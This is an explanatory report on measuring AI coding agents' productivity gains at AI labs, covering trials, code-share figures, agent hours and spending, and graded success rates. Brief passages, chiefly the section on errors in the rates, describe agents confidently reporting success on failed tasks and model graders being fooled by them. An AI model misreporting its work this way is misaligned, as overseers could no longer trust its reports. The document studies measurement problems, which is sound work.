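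METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, but also calls this type of trial "now unreliable". The two statements are compatible, but the evidence for acceleration rests partly on what participants told METR and on assumptions about the missing tasks. Those assumptions are reasonable because people seldom refuse to work without a tool that slows them down. However, developers in the original trial also thought that AI was helping them, so a preference for working with AI doesn't show how much time it saves.

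*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate how much of the speedup selection could have hidden. It started from an overall speedup of 6%, found effects between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers, and reached about 20% after adjusting for both. The analyst deliberately chose values that favoured a high speedup and didn't present 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because no reanalysis can recover tasks that never entered the trial.

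METR is considering several new designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from holding tasks back but make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to pick tasks based on the random assignment, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

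Researchers can estimate time savings with less effort if they forgo random assignment. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x. These savings are much larger than the trial results, but the evidence is weaker because it relies on a model's estimates for work that nobody did without AI, and it covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code.

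### After the code is written

The time developers save by writing code with AI is worth less if the next person struggles to understand that code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this in a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of the finished programs at random and extended it without AI.

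Whether the original developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second group took or to the quality of their code. In the first phase, developers with AI had finished sooner, with a median time saving of about 31%, but Borg and colleagues treat that comparison as observational because only the second phase was a randomised trial.

The study is reassuring about one-off changes that a professional made with an assistant's help. It took place in late 2024, before agents were common, and the assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat. An agent can now write an entire feature while its user reads little of the code. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of hundreds of such changes to the same codebase.

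Two trials from 2026 looked at programmers' understanding instead. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

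How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked about concepts may simply have been better learners.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

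Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer-science students build a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web game. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students didn't know that they would later have to answer questions about their code and extend it without the agent.

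Students with the agent built better games in less time, but they understood their code much less. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, even though they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse. The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

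Both trials measured understanding within an hour or two of a small task, so neither shows whether skills decline over months. Being unable to extend code by hand also matters less if an agent is always available to do it. But people who supervise agents have to notice when the agents' work is wrong, and the AI group in the Trio study did worst at debugging.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

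No published randomised trial appears to have tested coding agents on the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, or to have used the strongest agents of late 2026. The closest is a trial at Google, which also develops its own models, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). According to a summary by Borg and colleagues, 96 Google engineers did the same programming task with or without AI features such as code completion and chat. Those with AI were 21% faster on average, but the effect wasn't significant after the researchers accounted for the engineers' skill and familiarity with the task. The tools weren't agents, and a single set task is a small part of a lab's work.

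Some evidence suggests that agents help more than earlier tools. *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, from the newsletter RDEL, describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the agent OpenHands. Twenty experienced users of GitHub Copilot tried realistic tasks with both tools in random order. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show the total effect of either tool.

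Lab staff now have far better models than the participants in these trials had, so AI unreliability, one of the likelier reasons for the 2025 slowdown, should be much less of a problem. Other causes may persist. An engineer who has maintained a lab's training code for years has the same advantage over an agent that the open-source developers had, including knowledge that nobody has written down. A researcher writing a new experiment from scratch has less of that advantage, and even in 2025 METR expected AI to help more with such work.

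Labs also use agents in ways that these trials can't easily measure. Time per task is a poor guide to the output of somebody who runs ten agents at once, because each task may take longer while the person gets far more done. Their output is then limited by how many results they can check properly. Much of the extra output may also be work that nobody would have done by hand. If an agent builds a tool that would have taken a researcher two days, but that the researcher would never have built, the lab gains a tool of uncertain value rather than two days of the researcher's time. Even real savings in coding may not speed up everything else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that the gains only partly carried over to software output.

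A lab could run its own trial, but taking agents away from half of its staff would be expensive, and people used to agents may be slower without them than they were before agents existed. Randomly assigning early access to a new model while everyone else keeps the old one would be easier, and staff would have less reason to refuse. The lab would learn how much the new model adds, but not how much its agents add in total.

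## Lab records of how much work agents do

AI labs publish data from their own systems instead of trial results, including how many lines of code an agent wrote, how long it ran, how many tokens it used and how many experiments people started. These records cover real work by the people who build the models and show how that work changes from month to month. But they have no comparison group, and most of the numbers are hard to interpret without their definitions.

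### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Claude's share of the lines of code merged to production at Anthropic rose from low single digits to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's method for identifying Claude's lines misses some, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. People may therefore have typed much less than 20% of the merged lines.

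Anthropic's leaders have cited a higher figure, 90% or more. Their estimate also includes scripts and experimental code, such as a few lines a researcher runs once to draw a chart.

The higher figure goes back to March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked further, Amodei added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Several news articles left out this qualification.

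The AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the 90% figure was wrong for merged code. It estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of merged lines across the company and 90% on a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every script that was at all useful, but such code is hard to measure. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

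Redwood expected the AI-written share of merged code to reach 90% between nine and 15 months after Amodei's prediction. At 14 months, Anthropic's share was above 80% by a measure that the company considers conservative. Amodei was too early, but the trend was in the direction he described. Redwood had also asked Anthropic to publish a precise number with a definition, and the figure for merged lines partly meets that request.

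Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the code wouldn't show how much faster engineers work. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day by hand might now write 10 and have Claude write the other 90. Claude's share is then 90%, but the total hasn't changed, and the engineer might finish by noon or spend the whole day correcting Claude's code. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 900, the share is also 90%, but there is ten times as much code.

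Redwood guessed that a 90% share would mean an uplift of less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In the second case, if each of Claude's lines is worth a tenth of one of the engineer's, the 900 extra lines add as much value as 90 ordinary ones, for an uplift of 1.9x. One reader replied that this would require a large drop in the quality of merged code, since engineers are responsible for what they submit. But code can be well written and still add little value. For example, a polished web page for browsing experiment results may save each user at most a few minutes a week.

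### Eight times as many lines

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count.

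If Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code and the total rose eightfold, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing 60% more than before, so much of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or Claude's own work that the company failed to attribute. The calculation is rough, because Claude's share was above 80% and the eightfold rise describes a typical engineer rather than the whole company.

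Commits, which are saved sets of changes ranging from one line to thousands, have risen quickly too. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that commits per engineer at Anthropic rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Contracts per legal worker and data queries per data scientist both rose 3.1-fold, and deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold. A signed deal is closer to something of value than a commit is, and deals rose the least. But deals also depend on demand for Claude, so the 1.7-fold rise isn't a clean measure of uplift either.

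These numbers come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce. Two of its four authors are economists at Anthropic. Junior employees' share of technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so some of the change in output per engineer could come from a more senior staff. To account for this, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes staffing a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other changes that happened at the same time, such as a growing company having more work to do.

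A new line of code may also be worth less than an old one. METR (2026) gives three possible reasons:

- AI may be wordier, perhaps using more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function.
- People may be more than 20 times faster at low-stakes code that they would never have written by hand, and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Twenty such lines would be worth between one and four ordinary ones.
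- Researchers may write code that doesn't help their research because building things with AI is fun.

METR thinks Anthropic could settle some of this with internal data. METR still estimated an uplift of between 2.33 and 2.66 for Anthropic's researchers in one version of its calculation, which allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. That estimate includes no discount for these three problems.

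Code output has also risen sharply outside AI labs. According to Anthropic, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that weekly rate, it would receive about 14 billion a year, though the output of useful software has probably not grown 14-fold.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that doesn't count output at all. Its R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype, estimates how much of its AI research and development happens at each automation level. Mint's account of the method comes down to three steps:

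1. Anthropic examines records of its own work, including Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It places the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.
3. It calculates the share of the work at each level.

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. No August work was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. That leaves between 64% and 74% at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and less than 10% at the lower levels.

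Any such index depends heavily on how its makers weight the work. In a 40-hour week, for example, an agent might lead nine one-hour bug fixes while a researcher spends the other 31 hours on one investigation with an agent's help. In that case, 90% of the work is at AL4 if each task counts equally, but only about 23% is if each hour counts equally. Weighting by importance could give an even lower number, and people would disagree about the weights.

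Whoever assigns the levels also has to judge how closely a person directed the agent, which work records show only imperfectly. A Slack thread might contain an engineer's request and, three hours later, a message that the job is done. If the engineer corrected the agent five times in between, those corrections might appear only in the agent's session, so work at AL3 could look like AL4. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people may stop mentioning an agent's part in their work once it becomes routine.

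The line between AL3 and AL4 partly reflects habit. An engineer who trusts a new model may stop approving each step, which moves the same task up a level even if the model could have done it alone some months earlier. A jump from under 1% to 26% in half a year is too large to dismiss as a change in habit, but it may reflect both better models and people's growing willingness to let them work without approving each step.

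Along with the index, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents and divides its computing power. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics like these.

### Counting agents and their hours

Mint reports that in August 2026, roughly 30,000 agents were doing research or engineering at any given moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on other platforms. It also doesn't measure how much each agent gets done, so an agent searching logs counts the same as one fixing a training run.

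Anthropic's staff study instead compares the hours that agents and people work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' total working hours at the company passed people's for the first time in March 2026. That total includes agents that run on their own and interactive agents, which an employee directs. By August, the interactive agents alone were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

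Agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. At that rate, an agent is active for two hours of a ten-hour session, so counts of agent hours depend heavily on whether they include idle time. Agents also spend some of their active time managing other agents. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. This work may be necessary, as management is in a human team, but it adds agent hours without directly producing code or results.

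### OpenAI's spending on its own agents

OpenAI reports more about what its agents consume than about what they write. Its figures are for "researchers", meaning anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures cover most of the organisation's use of coding agents.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
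| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The September amounts come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. All the amounts use list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, so they don't show what OpenAI spent to run the agents.

Median spending roughly quadrupled in two months. Since the summer, the gap between the heaviest users and the median has widened in dollars but narrowed slightly in relative terms. The 90th percentile was nearly 12 times the median in mid-August, about seven times in September and almost ten times in October. OpenAI says that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true in relative terms of the last month in the table.

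Spending rises whether or not the work succeeds. An agent that tries six wrong fixes before it finds the right one uses more tokens than an agent that finds it immediately. Ten subagents that each read the same file use ten times the tokens of one. Switching to a more expensive model also raises spending even if the agents do the same work, and switching to a cheaper one can hide growth in the amount of work.

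Still, the spending is some evidence that the agents are useful. Computing power that runs a researcher's agents can't serve customers or train models, and OpenAI has let this use grow very fast. The evidence would be stronger if researchers paid for their agents out of a fixed budget, because they would then have more reason to stop an agent whose work is worth less than it costs.

### Agent-workdays and parallel agents

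OpenAI measures running time in agent-workdays, each equal to one agent running for eight hours. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure. This isn't directly comparable with the August figure, because calendar days include weekends. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per human workday, so running time more than doubled in the two months after August. The same conversion gives about 0.7 for May, which fits OpenAI's statement that people were still working more hours than agents then.

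An agent-workday isn't the same as a day of human labour. Agents work faster than people but can also spend hours on a task and fail, so eight agent-workdays could produce much more than eight days of human work, or nothing.

Two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at their peak, according to Infobae, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI uses each person's daily peak and includes subagents in the count. If a researcher opens one session and its main agent runs 15 subagents for five minutes, the researcher's peak that day is 16. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many separate projects anyone is supervising.

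The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives the largest multiple in these reports, a 124-fold rise in the typical research employee's output between December 2025 and the summer. The typical researcher had barely used agents at the start of that period, so almost any regular use would have produced a huge multiple. Over a longer period, code per active contributor across the company rose only several-fold from its level before 2025.

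### What the agents work on

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's six phases of AI development. In January 2026, most tokens went into research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the *Build* phase. By August, token use had grown in every phase. It had increased notably for technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

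A breakdown by tokens makes planning look like a small part of the work. A decision to abandon a research direction can be written in a paragraph, but the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning might account for few of their tokens. The breakdown is therefore better evidence of where agents' effort goes than of who makes the important decisions.

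Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint. For R&D that AI was driving, the share going to safety was about 12%.

One of OpenAI's records suggests more directly that agents have taken over work from people. Researchers used to ask other teams for technical support in an internal channel, but they now post fewer new questions there, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments have seen fewer visitors in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Fewer questions don't prove that agents gave good answers, but a researcher whose experiment kept crashing would probably ask a person again. OpenAI hasn't quantified the time saved.

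### Experiments and computing power

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than tokens or hours. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It has risen along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over the same period, which makes the cause hard to identify.

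The relationship is simple arithmetic:

experiments per person = computing power per person / computing power per experiment

Suppose a researcher had 1,000 chip-hours a week in 2025 (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and ran ten experiments of 100 chip-hours each. A year later, the researcher has 2,500 chip-hours a week and runs 25 experiments of the same size. The number of experiments alone doesn't show what caused the increase. If the researcher was short of chips in 2025, the new chips explain the whole increase. If the researcher was short of time, the increase is due to agents, because the extra chips would have sat idle without agents to write and launch the experiments.

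The size of experiments can change as well. If the average falls from 100 chip-hours to 50, the same 2,500 chip-hours are enough for 50 experiments. Agents could cause this by making small tests easy to set up, which might be an improvement, since a small test can avoid the need for a large run. Other changes could also make experiments smaller. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, computing power in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed moved partly to other kinds of model. If experiments on those models were smaller, the restrictions would partly explain the August record.

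OpenAI could learn more by comparing teams that have similar amounts of computing power but use agents to different degrees. It would still have to judge how useful the experiments were. An agent can easily run 20 variations of an idea when an experienced researcher would have run only the three that mattered. The other 17 would raise the experiment count while using chips that another team needed.

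### Comparing labs

Other developers have published less, and their figures measure different things. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure covers all of Google, not just its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and dates from before coding agents were common. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg predicted in April 2025 that AI might do half of development within a year. The Chinese lab MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow in its reinforcement-learning research.

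These percentages can't be used to rank the labs, because MiniMax's figure is a share of a workflow and Anthropic's 80% is a share of merged lines. The lab with the lower number could be the more automated one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and suggests combining several with different weaknesses. Its proposed metrics include how researchers divide their time and how a company's R&D spending splits between capital and labour. These would be easier to compare across companies than lines of code, because line counts also depend on how verbosely an agent writes.

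## How often agents succeed on real lab tasks

A lab's usage figures include agents' failed work as well as their successful work, so OpenAI and Anthropic also estimate how often agents complete the tasks staff give them. Unlike benchmark tasks, these tasks involve the lab's own code, data and unwritten habits. They also have no answer key, so both companies use a language model to read the records and judge the outcome.

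### How a model grades a session

In an invented session, a researcher asks an agent why a new model's score on a maths test fell overnight. The agent blames the latest training data. The researcher replies that it has compared the wrong two versions of the model, so the agent starts again, finds a fault in the program that marks the answers, repairs it and reruns the test. A grading model would work through the record roughly like this:

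1. It identifies the task, which is to explain and repair the drop in the score.
2. It estimates how long a skilled person would have needed, perhaps three hours.
3. It looks for evidence of the outcome, such as a merged repair and a score back at its old level.
4. It counts interventions, the points at which the person corrected, redirected or took over from the agent. Here there was one.

The agent succeeded with one intervention. This session raises the success rate if the lab counts assisted work as a success and lowers it otherwise.

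In September 2026, OpenAI described a grader of this kind. The results included only tasks for which the grader could find a real outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one intervention. If the overall success rate for tasks of that length had been 60%, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention.

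The standard of evidence for success matters even more than the rule on help. In its study of about 400,000 sessions from outside users, Anthropic first had a model judge whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. It dropped the sessions with no clear goal, almost 8% of the total. Other graders then scored the signs of success and of failure. Anthropic counted a success as "verified" only if the model had judged the session a success and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

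Users with at least an intermediate grasp of their subject reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, and at least partial success in 91% to 92%. A company could truthfully report either rate. The verified rate probably misses many real successes, because a user who gets a correct answer may leave without confirming it. Managers had slightly higher verified rates than software engineers, and Anthropic suspects this is partly because managers are more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

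### OpenAI's rates from March to October

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed research tasks with no human intervention at all:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on the shorter ones. If typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, the logistic curve used to calculate time horizons reaches 50% success at about 54 minutes for the March figures and about two hours and 20 minutes for the October figures. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the estimates give a rough sense of the size of the change.

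These figures don't continue the series from September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method by then, and that the breakdown by type of work covers 1 August to 18 October. The table below combines rates from OpenAI's report with others that TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* took from it. The categories vary in breadth and may overlap.

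| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Among real lab tasks, coding agents do worst at several kinds of coding. One likely reason is that this code has to meet many requirements at once. Code that serves a model to customers, for example, has to produce the right output, run fast on particular chips, handle thousands of simultaneous requests and fit into a large existing system. An agent that meets each of four independent requirements 70% of the time will meet all four only 24% of the time.

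Monitoring a run is easier. The agent reads numbers and error messages that the run produces anyway, and whether a warning was right usually becomes clear soon afterwards. Many checks also find nothing wrong. If one check in ten involves a real fault, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90% of the time without catching any faults. OpenAI's 79% is lower than that, so its monitoring tasks probably involve more than a yes-or-no answer. A lab would still want to know separately how many real faults the agents caught.

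Some of the spread may come from people's caution. A large training run is expensive, so a researcher may change a setting before launch even if the agent's choice would have worked. The task then no longer counts as an unaided success. Nobody needs to step in when an agent summarises yesterday's results, because a poor summary does little harm.

Task length probably matters too, since a person may need ten minutes to answer a technical question and several days to write serving code. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic also found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

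Work that can't be checked quickly seems to be harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team centred on Princeton University, tested agents on the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer them. The original authors then reviewed the papers that the agents wrote and rejected both.

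The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. When an automated reviewer raised problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that agents had written them, may have preferred their own approach to the question. But giving up the best idea on the first day and stopping early are problems regardless of the reviewers' preferences.

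### Anthropic's 76%

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on them reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Over the past year, staff have corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over from it less and less often, including on the hardest work.

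Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need and Anthropic groups them by how well the person can specify the problem. A vague problem may take 20 minutes or several days. Anthropic's example is a case of crashing training jobs that Claude traced to a debugging flag, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days of work. Nobody can convert one company's rate into the other's without knowing the mix of task lengths.

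The two companies may also have different rules on how much help an agent can receive. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked "without requiring corrections". A session in which Claude asks which dataset to use, and the engineer answers, could therefore count as successful. OpenAI might not count it as unaided, depending on how its grader treats answers to the agent's own questions. The companies also have different codebases, agents, staff and grading models, and their figures are five months apart.

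"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning in Anthropic's data than in the Princeton study. Anthropic's example is a crash whose cause was unknown at first, but anyone could tell it was fixed once the jobs ran again. A question that takes researchers months to answer may have no such clear sign of success, so a 76% success rate on problems like the crash is compatible with two failures out of two on longer research questions.

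Neither success rate is comparable with Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out, that index describes who does most of the work under supervision, and it weights tasks by human working time. It doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds, since Claude could lead only a quarter of the work and succeed at nearly all of it.

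### Errors in the rates

A grading model can pass a failed task because the agent confidently reported success. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists AI evaluation of AI-generated work among the problems Anthropic acknowledges in its measurements. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of tasks, and the grader passes 95% of the successes and 15% of the failures. The measured success rate will be 47%. If the agents' failures become more convincing and the grader starts to pass 30% of them, the measured rate will rise to 56% with no improvement in the work.

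Anthropic checked the graders in its study of outside users. Separate automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the graders labelled as creating or changing code. That is good evidence that a model can tell what kind of work took place, but judging whether the work was correct is harder. The graders' labels also matched those of a strong reference model on most sessions, though two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the code. Test results are limited evidence too, since maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench patches that pass the tests.

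Leaving out uncertain sessions can make the reported success rate too high or too low. Suppose a grader reads 100 sessions, can't tell whether 20 of them succeeded, and finds 37 successes among the other 80. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 20 uncertain sessions failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. Sessions without a clear outcome probably include a lot of exploratory research, which agents seem to be worse at, and sessions that people abandoned in frustration. They also include quick successes that left no trace. The first two groups seem likely to outweigh the third for long tasks, so the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

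Part of the improvement over time may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, a caveat Infobae attributes to OpenAI itself. For example, suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of delegated tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate is about 30%. If monitoring grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

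The mix of work can shift within months. Among Anthropic's outside users, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about half a year. A shift can also hide progress if the tasks get harder. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes some of this effect, though a three-hour task from October may still be harder than a three-hour task from March. People may also have learned to write better instructions, which helps the lab as much as a better model would, but the gain might not carry over to new staff.

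Better agents probably account for much of the rise. The success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, and it would take a large shift towards easy work to produce those increases. New models also improved quickly on fixed tests during the same months. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from better agents without holding the task constant.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Participants couldn't choose an easier task, and measuring the script's running time left little room for judgment in scoring.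 However, a single optimisation task can't represent the full range of lab work, which includes monitoring and serving code.

### Choosing the next step

An agent can succeed at every task it receives while people make all the important choices about direction. Anthropic's next-step test covers some of those choices. At the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, another copy of Claude acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

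Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, mainly to check the judge for bias. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour suggestions from models. Hindsight could still have affected the results, because the judge could see how each session ended, including that the detours had gone badly and the strong moves had gone well. This gives a model's untested suggestion an advantage over a move known to have failed and a disadvantage against one known to have succeeded.

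A real working week contains both kinds of moment. If q is the share at which the researcher would take a detour, the model wins overall at a rate of

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

which reaches 50% when q is about 0.68. Researchers would have to go astray at roughly two-thirds of their decisions before Mythos Preview's suggestions won half of the comparisons. This treats the 20% as Mythos Preview's own rate, although Anthropic reports it for the models in general. It is also somewhat unfair to the models, because a model that proposes the same good move as the researcher can't do better than a tie.

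The results suggest using Claude for a second opinion, but not letting it choose the research direction by default. Researchers usually can't tell at the time whether their current plan is a detour, so even if Claude only gives second opinions, following every suggestion would lead them to abandon some good ideas along with some dead ends.

### When delegation saves time

A success rate of 46% may sound too low to be useful, but whether it is depends on how much human time each attempt takes. Let H be the time a person would need to do the task, p the agent's success rate, and c the time the person spends on briefing the agent and checking the result. Assume for now that the person recognises every failure, that a failed attempt is worthless, and that the person then does the task by hand. The expected human time is

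c + (1 − p)H

Delegation saves time when the expected total time is less than H, or when c is less than pH. For a three-hour task at October's 46% success rate, briefing and checking can take up to 83 minutes. At March's rate of 23%, the limit was 41 minutes. If briefing and checking take half an hour in October, the expected total is 2.12 hours instead of three, an uplift of about 1.4x on that task, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

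Longer tasks can allow more time for checking, even though agents succeed at them less often. A six-hour task with a 35% success rate allows 2.1 hours. But the person checking will probably need more of that time, because longer tasks tend to produce more code and more decisions to check.

Researchers can save more time than these averages suggest if they can predict which tasks an agent will complete. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of a researcher's three-hour tasks and a 12% chance on the other half, for an average of 46%. The researcher spends an hour briefing the agent and checking its work on each task. Delegating every task saves an average of 0.38 hours per task. Delegating only the half with the higher chance of success saves an average of 1.4 hours per delegated task, or 0.7 hours per task across all the tasks.

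Failed attempts are often useful too. If a failed attempt still completes a third of the work, the limit for the three-hour task rises from 1.38 to 1.92 hours. A task also counts as unsuccessful in OpenAI's unaided rate if the agent needed a single two-minute correction, even though the agent may have saved the researcher most of an afternoon.

The riskiest assumption is that people recognise every failure. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. The company's checks have also missed errors in mathematics. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others the next day. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it.

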